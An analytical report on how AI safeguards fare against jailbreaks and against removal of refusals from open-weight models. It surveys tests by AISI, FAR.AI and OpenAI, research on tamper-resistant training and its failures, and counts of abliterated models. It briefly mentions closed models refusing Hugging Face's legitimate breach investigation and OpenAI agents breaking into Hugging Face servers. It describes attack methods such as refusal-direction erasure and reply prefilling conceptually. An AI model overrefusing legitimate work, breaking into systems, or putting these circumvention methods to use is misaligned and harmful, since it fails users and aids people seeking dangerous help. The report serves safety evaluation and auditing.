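The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested, though the institute does not say how many it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

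The main evidence of progress is a comparison of two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, so this comparison is weak evidence about other subjects. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's team of attackers, put the effort of jailbreaking at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. AISI also found that basic jailbreaks anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

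Testers have continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had identified. For the next family of models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before release, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

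The earlier test was about biology and the later ones about cyberattacks, so the figures of 7 and 6 hours don't show a decline. For GPT-5.6, AISI could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the filters classified each message, which a real attacker could not do. But real attackers outnumber AISI's testers and can keep trying after the test ends.

A cheaper kind of test gave a very different result for the same model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. FAR.AI built the attacks from publicly documented techniques and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

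| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, withstood everything FAR.AI tried in the same month that OpenAI disclosed AISI's successful attacks. Both results can be true because AISI had better access and could invent new attacks in response to what it saw. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and says that meeting it does not make a model secure. Its comparison of models is still useful because it shows that Grok and Gemini lacked protection against attacks that the other two developers had already learned to stop.

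heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found defences to be improving but still breakable, and adds that open-weight models are particularly vulnerable. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an evaluation in which 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model failed at least some of the time.

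### What the filters contribute

Most published jailbreak results are for a whole system, so they don't show whether the model refused or a filter stopped the answer. The GPT-5.6 system card is unusually helpful because OpenAI tested some of the layers of protection separately.

The model's own refusals are the first safeguard. For Sol and the mid-sized Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. If the activations suggest a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to block it. For all three GPT-5.6 models, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which checks them against OpenAI's policy and can block the answer. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and may restrict or ban the user.

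OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. It then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with and without blocking. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without one. Under the jailbreak, it solved 10.0 percent with the blocking OpenAI had at the time, and none after OpenAI made further changes.

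In this test, the model's refusals did almost nothing against the jailbreak, and the blocking stopped most of what got past them. But OpenAI ran the test on its own product, reported only one attack, and got the final zero only after strengthening the system against that attack. The test also doesn't measure how much refusals help against ordinary requests. The model solved 83.6 percent of the tasks with no jailbreak, so either it didn't normally refuse them or OpenAI used a version that wouldn't refuse.

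Other results in the system card suggest that the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 came mainly from safeguards outside the model. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks against the models alone, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged 94.3 percent of Sol's answers to severe biological requests safe, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8 percent. Sol also refused fewer harmless biology requests. OpenAI reported that its new cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. A developer with strong filters can let its model refuse a little less, but that model will be less safe wherever the filters are missing.

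The filters also miss some unsafe content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biological cases and 80.6 percent of the cyber cases. Attackers search for inputs that defeat both the model and the monitor, and AISI found such inputs in every round. OpenAI also measured the two layers' failure rates on different examples, so multiplying them doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much gets through. For biological cases, a 5.7 percent rate of unsafe answers and a 5.2 percent miss rate would give about 0.3 percent.

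Training can still make a substantial difference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that new training techniques led the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Training has also helped against a related attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. On known prompt injection attacks involving search and other tools, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol, out of a possible 1.

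These are the developer's own tests, and good results on known attacks may not carry over to new ones. But the results count against the view that safety training has stopped improving and filters provide all the protection. OpenAI has also begun to connect safety training with filters. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An auditor testing from an ordinary account would not see those extra refusals, and they depend on OpenAI flagging the right users.

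### How a jailbreak differs from removal

The provider of a closed model has ways to respond to a jailbreak that the developer of an open-weight model lacks after a removal.

| | Jailbreak of a closed model | Removal from an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | One conversation, or until the provider blocks it if people can reuse it | As long as anyone keeps the altered copy |
| Whether the provider can see it | Often, through filters, logs and account monitoring | Not when the copy runs on someone else's machine |
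| Whether the provider can patch it | Yes, for all users, though a variation may still work | No |
| Skill needed | Hours of expert work for the best-defended systems, but little for weak ones or to reuse a known jailbreak | Basic technical skill and suitable hardware, or very little to run a copy that someone else has altered |

How long a jailbreak lasts matters most for harm that takes many steps. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress and might lose their account. A universal jailbreak avoids much of that work, so OpenAI concentrates on finding and blocking those. An attacker using an altered model wouldn't need a jailbreak at any step.

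Hosted fine-tuning falls between the two columns, because the customised model's refusals stay weakened, but the provider can still monitor or withdraw it. Jailbreaks of open-weight models are also an exception, since the developer cannot patch them. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

These differences may lead an attacker to give up on a well-defended closed model and alter an open-weight one instead. AISI cites outside estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay access to its most dangerous abilities by that long, giving others time to prepare. They can't prevent access once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

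### Reading a jailbreak test

A resisted jailbreak is evidence about the attacks the testers tried. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its 1,500 attacks at random, and none of those 1,000 was a universal jailbreak of Sol. An auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of attacks assembled the same way would be universal jailbreaks. That conclusion would be sound for a casual attacker using known techniques, but the auditor could not have predicted from it what AISI's specialists could do in a few hours.

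A successful jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can fail, but its importance depends on what it makes possible and who could use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each one from 0 to 3 on four things: how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the forum advises against relying on it yet. Even so, its distinctions would help an auditor avoid giving a trick that works on one mild request the same weight as a universal jailbreak.

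After a jailbreak succeeds, the auditor needs to know how quickly the provider noticed and whether the repair works. Checking the repair requires trying close variations of the reported attack, because a provider can block one input and leave similar ones open. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. An auditor in that position would have no evidence that the update worked. How quickly the provider needs to act depends on the harm. Banning an account after ten suspicious requests could interrupt a long cyberattack, but it would be too late if the first answer contained everything the user needed.

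Jailbreak tests of the whole system also don't show how much of its resistance comes from safety training. An auditor can find out by asking for the same attacks to be run with the filters on and off. This is practical, since OpenAI has already disabled selected safeguards so that AISI could test parts of its system separately. If the provider offers only a combined result, the auditor can credit the safeguards as a whole but not the model's refusals alone. A combined result also applies only to systems with the same protections. For example, Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, lacks the activation classifiers that protect Sol, so a good result for Sol would not justify relying on Luna's safeguards.

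## Can safety training be made hard to remove?

Researchers have found ways to make a model's safeguards harder to remove, but independent testers have broken many of these defences by repeating the original attack or trying a slightly different one. The defences matter most for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy has only the protection built into its weights.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. A developer can guard against it by making it hard either to remove the model's refusals or to teach the model dangerous knowledge it lacks. A model without that knowledge can reveal little that is dangerous even if it complies with every request, which lowers what auditors call inherent risk.

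| Approach | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Rehearsing tampering during training | Ignorance in one version, refusals in another |
| Disrupting the model's internal activity on harmful material | Mainly refusals |
| Disguising the internal signal for refusal | Refusals |
| Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining | Ignorance |

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated tampering, a method they call Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a temporary copy to undo the safeguard. After each attempt, it measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. Training minimises a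 weighted sum:

λ₁ × harm after simulated tampering + λ₂ × loss of ordinary ability

The second term is necessary because a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers, but the model would then be useless.

The defense's success depended heavily on how the developer measured the harm. Earlier work had trained models to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about its next word worked better, and eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout its training.

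The main version of TAR restricts knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The researchers tested for this knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, on which guessing scores 25 percent. They tried up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguard withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, where each step is one update of the weights. Their claim covers only attackers who fine-tune the model using much less computing power than pretraining took. Someone with enough computing power for pretraining could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

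Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the claim using the TAR developers' own code and model, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that scored at chance on the biology questions before the attacks. The developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45 percent. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The best run of every attack scored above 60 percent, close to the model's score before TAR.

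The developers' figures fell within the range of these new runs, so they were genuine. But someone who wants the knowledge back can try again. The version of the TAR paper that Qi, Wei and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, though a later revision claimed only hundreds. The earlier version also reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. That average is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one attack to work. In the developers' own tests, one attack using LoRA had already largely broken the safeguard.

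Qi, Wei and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. TAR seemed to make the attacker's training unstable in its first few steps, which could damage the model before it relearned anything. When training went smoothly, the model relearned the knowledge. A defence of this kind can withstand many attacks that share a weakness, such as unstable early training, and still fail against an ordinary attack without that weakness.

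### Whether the knowledge had gone

Representation noising, or RepNoise, is meant to destroy the internal patterns a model uses to answer harmful questions. The developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful examples look like random noise at every layer. Rosati and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

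The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi, Wei and colleagues changed only the order, shuffling the examples differently in each of five runs. At two of the three training speeds they tested, the most harmful run produced a model about as harmful as a Llama 2 model without RepNoise after the same attack. The attack succeeded more consistently when they used standard training software.

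RepNoise and the main version of TAR are both said to remove information from a model, but a further experiment cast doubt on this. If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on an unrelated subject shouldn't bring that knowledge back. But training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's readiness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its score on dangerous biology after training on material that its developers had wanted it to keep. Both methods had apparently made the information harder to reach without erasing it.

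Testers could recover knowledge from an early TAR model just by changing how they asked the questions. It scored 25 percent when they compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, but more than 45 percent when they put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. An auditor who used only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this knowledge. A later version fixed this fault but was too cautious with harmless biology questions. The TAR model also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

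### Disguising the refusal signal

Some defences try to stop an attacker from erasing a model's refusal direction, which the attacker finds by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a method, DDO, that misleads this comparison with a decoy signal. DDO rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's work so that they produce a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction when the model detects a harmful request. The attacker's comparison then picks up mostly the decoy, and erasing it leaves the refusals in place.

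In the simplest case, geometry gives the overlap between the direction that the attacker erases and the true one:

overlap = refusal part of the measured difference / size of the whole difference

An overlap of 1 means the attacker has found the refusal direction exactly, and 0 means the attacker has missed it completely. If the refusal part has size 1 and there is no other difference, the overlap is 1. Adding a decoy of size 10 at right angles to the refusal direction reduces the overlap to about 0.1.

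An attacker can respond by erasing several directions, so the developer may need several decoys. If k decoys share a fixed amount of energy equally, each can be at most 1/√k as strong as a single decoy, so sixteen would each be at most a quarter as strong. Muhamed and colleagues saw this trade-off in practice. Dividing the decoy neurons into four groups instead of one raised the success rate of the simplest edit from 10 to 27 percent, but lowered that of an edit erasing 16 directions from 5 to 2 percent.

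The researchers compared DDO with several defences that require further training. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, divert the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. RepBend also reshapes this activity, while ReFAT simulates erasing the refusal direction during training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with after an attack. The last column covers attacks in which the attacker recalculated the direction after each erasure, up to eight times.

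| Defence | Standard edit | Automated search for a weight edit | Repeated edits, worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not stated |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

All four defences did very well against the standard edit but failed on more than half of the requests against an attacker who kept adapting. ReFAT gave almost no protection against the automated search, although that search, like the standard edit, targets the refusal direction. The DDO results in the table don't describe a single model that an auditor could examine, because the two best results come from a version with one decoy neuron per layer and the 65 percent comes from a version with eight groups of decoys.

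DDO's main advantage is speed. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. It also kept the success rate of the standard edit below 10 percent in all six model families in the main tests. Circuit breakers did much worse on some of them, reducing the rate only from 66.5 to 65.0 percent on a Gemma 2 model. But Muhamed and colleagues trained the rival defences themselves and tried only three to five configurations of each, so a specialist might have got better results from them.

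DDO also assumes that the attacker doesn't use fine-tuning, the method that researchers had used to undo safety training since 2023. It also assumes that the attacker can't get the weights from before the defence, so it can't protect a model that its developer has already released without DDO.

### Attacks the defences were not built for

TAR has the opposite gap, since its developers tested it against fine-tuning but not against direct edits. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tried two training-free attacks on models protected by TAR or SEAM. SEAM links harmful and useful learning so that harmful fine-tuning should damage the whole model. One attack erased the refusal direction, and the other started the model's reply with a few cooperative words.

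Before the attacks, the protected models complied with fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests in most tests. Erasing the refusal direction raised the share to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the test. Writing the start of the model's reply for it usually had a much smaller effect. The table gives the results of erasing the direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test set | Defence | No attack | One edit, chosen in advance | Best of 96 edits |
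|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

The last column counts a request as met if any of 96 edits worked, so it overstates what one altered model would do. But an attacker with the weights can try many edits, and a few were often enough. With five edits chosen in advance, the attack succeeded on 90 percent of HarmBench requests against SEAM. Two of the TAR cells have two values because the paper reports different figures in different places. For HarmBench, 77 percent is more plausible than 33, since the best of 96 edits should do at least as well as a single one.

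TAR clearly resisted these edits better than SEAM, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge more. The TAR version scored 47.4 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 68.0 percent for the original model and 63.0 percent for the SEAM version. Some of the TAR version's apparent safety may come from this general loss of ability.

Kuo and colleagues then built a defence that simulates erasing the refusal direction during training, and combined it with TAR. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning made the combined version comply with 43 percent of harmful requests, compared with 77 percent for the undefended model. Erasing the direction made it comply with 67 percent, compared with 99 percent. The combined defence helped against both attacks, but both still worked on a large share of requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete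 measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources.

### Testing 21 models in the same way

Different studies use different attacks and scores, so a defence can look good because its developers chose an easy test. Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* to fix this, and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Two kinds fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one changed its internal activity while it ran. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened with methods including TAR, ReFAT and circuit breakers.

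For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The researchers kept the one that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 percent of its starting value. Without this limit, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59 to 18 percent. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

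After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored from 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning methods that borrow from jailbreaks were especially effective, and one of them produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Hossain and colleagues also tried a few attacks on larger models, outside the main comparison. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, while the version with 8 billion weights scored 0.83, so the larger model's size did not appear to protect it.

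Of the five hardened models, the TAR model had the largest reduction in the worst harmfulness score, at 0.12. But it answered only about 18 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended original. About 8 points of this loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The 10 percent limit doesn't count this loss because it is measured from the model's score after hardening. An auditor therefore has to compare the hardened model with both the original and the attacked version.

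Another hardened model, which used a method called CRL, had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the original model. After deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85. CRL might therefore help a business that customises a model in good faith, but not stop someone who wants to remove its refusals.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, yet deliberate attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. Four others hardly changed the average harmfulness score on the two models with standard post-training.

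Some of these defences were meant for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues created a much shorter attack, in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful, and tuned two of the defences against it. The gains were sometimes large. A defence called Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness, with or without this tuning.

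These results fit a wider gap that Casper and colleagues found between the resistance developers claim and the resistance outside testers measure. But the results apply only to defences meant to preserve refusals, because *TamperBench* did not test models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of pretraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. TAR instead tries to suppress knowledge after the model has acquired it. Training on an unrelated subject restored the TAR model's score, but such training cannot restore facts that a model has never seen.

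Someone can still supply the missing knowledge, most directly by finding the material that the developer removed and training the model on it. This takes more effort than removing refusals, because a few examples can teach a model to comply in general but can't teach it a whole field of biology. A user may not need to train the model, since a capable model can read a document in its prompt or find one with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous material is also hard to obtain.

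How well filtering works also depends on how much data it removes. Halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss seemed to make little difference to its biology scores, perhaps because enough general science remained for the model to infer much of what was missing. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing harms such as fraud and hate speech, which need little more than ordinary language skills. A developer who has finished pretraining can't add filtering without training a new model.

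Safety pretraining combines filtering the training data with teaching the model how to behave. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights, pretrained with different combinations of safety measures. Some versions learned only from text that a classifier had rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, from labels marking harmful text, or from conversations in which a model refused. The study tested each version on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after an edit that removed a refusal direction from the model's internal activity as it ran.

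Before the edit, the version with filtering and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other version, but afterwards it stopped refusing many of them. Adding labels or refusal conversations reduced this loss, which was smallest in the version with every measure. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining measures spreads safety through more of the model's activity, making it harder to remove with a single edit.

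The edit may have been too weak to show how much protection this gives. It removed no refusals from an ordinary Qwen3 model, whereas the standard edit that Muhamed and colleagues used made an undefended Qwen3-8B comply with 90.7 percent of harmful requests. That edit might have removed more refusals from the safety-pretrained versions. The test also measured only refusals, so it doesn't show whether filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of the model.

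### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders can reply that a safeguard is useful even if it only makes removal harder. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as a way to increase the resources an attacker needs, not as a complete guarantee. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still do this in some cases, and compare them to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the safe can be opened, and can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

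The argument is strongest for hosted fine-tuning, because the weak attack in *TamperBench* resembles a customer's upload containing a few bad examples, and the provider can limit how long the training runs. A tuned defence could reduce the damage, and the provider's filters and tests could deal with some of what remains. An auditor could give some credit for that if the tests covered the amounts of training and harmful data the service allows.

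An attacker with an open-weight model decides how long to train it and which tools to use. Removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost less than $2.50 in computing, so even if a defence made this a hundred times more expensive, it would still cost less than $250. That might discourage a curious user, but hardly anyone planning serious harm. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could be a greater obstacle, because the attacker would also need that material and enough expertise to check that the model had learned it.

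The comparison with safes also fails once someone publishes an altered model. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but only the first person has to do the work of removing a model's refusals. Later users need only find the published file and a machine that can run it.

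## How common are altered models outside the laboratory?

Anyone can download thousands of altered models, meaning copies whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, but nobody knows how many people use them or what for. The main counts come from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models.

### What the counts include

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR article, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. That count covers only models whose refusals someone removed by editing the weights, so it leaves out models altered by fine-tuning. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, reported a larger number in October. It found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories in late September that advertised models as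 uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

The counts are four months apart and measure different things. A repository is a folder of files, and people often repackage one altered model in several compressed versions for different computers. The larger count also covers any method of removal and relies on uploaders' descriptions. An uploader may call a model uncensored when it still refuses many requests, as some of the models Young edited did.

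Growth alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US government, told NPR that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those altered in other ways. If so, the site had at most a little over 12,000 altered models in May. For growth alone to explain the count of 29,000 in late September, that total would have had to more than double, so the second count may have used much looser criteria.

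The maker of one tool for removing safety training told the Financial Times that people have used it to create more than 3,500 models and have downloaded those models 13 million times. The article appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. These are his own figures for his own product, and even if they are accurate, neither shows how many people use altered models. They give an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, but one person may download the same model repeatedly, or try it once and delete it. There could also be more users than downloads, because one person can put an altered model behind a website and let thousands of others use it.

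The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in a test that took less than ten minutes and needed no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. The test shows that someone outside a research laboratory can remove safeguards, but the article gives no refusal rates to measure how thoroughly they were removed. Google didn't dispute the general problem, and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

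### How soon an altered copy appears

In 2024, an abliterated version of a new open-weight model took more than 24 days on average to appear online, and it now takes less than three. These are Tech Against Terrorism's figures, which ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* took from a report in WIRED. Last summer, the group found copies advertised as an abliterated version of an Alibaba model within a day of the model's release. The toolmaker says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

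The three-day average measures the time from a model's release to the publication of an altered copy. Removing the safety training can itself take only minutes for a smaller model, according to Tech Against Terrorism. The average may therefore have fallen since 2024 as much because interest has grown as because tools have improved. CBS News gives the figure for popular models, so altered copies of obscure ones may take longer to appear. An auditor who starts work a week after a popular model's release should expect altered copies to be in circulation already.

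### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism also published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which put almost 2,500 requests to 27 systems, including two altered models. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the altered models complied with 89 and 100 percent of dangerous requests.

The second edition, published in October, was much larger. The group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each was given 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. These seem to be 209 requests in three versions each, since ENTER.CO says the testers posed more than 200 requests in turn as an avowed terrorist, as part of a clandestine operation and as a safety researcher.

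The benchmark gives each model a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Eighty-one models failed, 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed.

The National reported in October that all 13 altered models failed. Failing alone doesn't distinguish them from ordinary models, because if the 13 are among the 81 models that failed, then 68 of the other 121 failed too. The rule is so strict that the unaltered Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 and was not one of the two models that passed.

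The scores show the effect of removal much better. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safety training intact, and an abliterated version scored about 3. This drop fits the laboratory results and is too large to depend on the benchmark's exact pass mark. In one example, the original refused to advise on an attack, while the altered version responded warmly and listed 18 points.

Models that still had their safety training gave an avowed terrorist a usable answer in just under 2 percent of cases, but gave one to someone claiming, without proof, to be a safety researcher in 16.9 percent. The 2 percent average probably leaves out the 13 altered models, which answered nearly everything and would have pushed it much higher. A person willing to lie about who they are can therefore get some harmful answers without an altered model, though far from all of them.

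As CBS News notes, the benchmark records only whether a model supplies the requested answer. It doesn't test whether anyone could use that answer. Removing refusals usually leaves a model's knowledge intact, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and 18 confidently stated points may contain little that is correct or new.

Tech Against Terrorism also has a stake in how people read its results, because it wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks and offers its own to the industry. This gives readers more reason to question its choice of pass mark than the comparison between an original model and its altered copy, which anyone with the files could repeat.

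### Evidence of harm

The benchmark's report found only one documented case of extremists using these models, a paid chatbot. According to LBC, a man who calls himself a National Socialist took a model whose safeguards had been removed, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins, but LBC describes nobody who acted on the answers. LBC's headline, that extremists are removing safety controls to help plan attacks, goes further than this finding.

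Tech Against Terrorism separately tracks public cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack. Its tracker lists more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. These figures are not specific to altered models. One case, cited by The National, is the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. One of the plotters had researched the device using YouTube and ChatGPT, a closed system with its safeguards in place. The figures also don't establish that the attackers would have failed without AI, only that they used it.

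Other evidence about terrorist groups concerns AI in general. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda and attack planning. The evidence on altered models in particular is mainly anecdotal, and some of the people involved may have been boasting. NPR reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.

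Investigators would find it hard to gather better evidence, because an altered model can run on a laptop with no internet connection and no company holds a record of the conversation. The traces are mainly on the user's computer, which the police would have to seize and search, whereas a plotter who uses ChatGPT leaves an account and a log. Any public list is therefore likely to overrepresent cases involving closed models. The lack of documented cases is a reason not to claim that altered models have already caused many deaths, but it is poor evidence that people aren't misusing them.

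Researchers also disagree about what kind of harm to look for. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI as a future event, and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about models encouraging people than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could encourage an isolated person to go further. A test of whether a model supplies instructions would miss that effect.

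### Legitimate uses

People also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A police force may want to simulate a terrorist attack, and a security researcher may need to examine how malicious code works. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that a model that refuses their legitimate questions hinders the mission. The paper measures refusals of military questions in 31 public models and tests whether abliterating a military model is enough to solve the problem.

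Hugging Face had a similar experience this summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attempted attack. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Jernite used the case to argue that "abliterated" shouldn't be equated with "harmful", though he didn't say the Chinese models had been altered. His example is at least as good an argument for open weights, because users control those models and no provider can withhold them.

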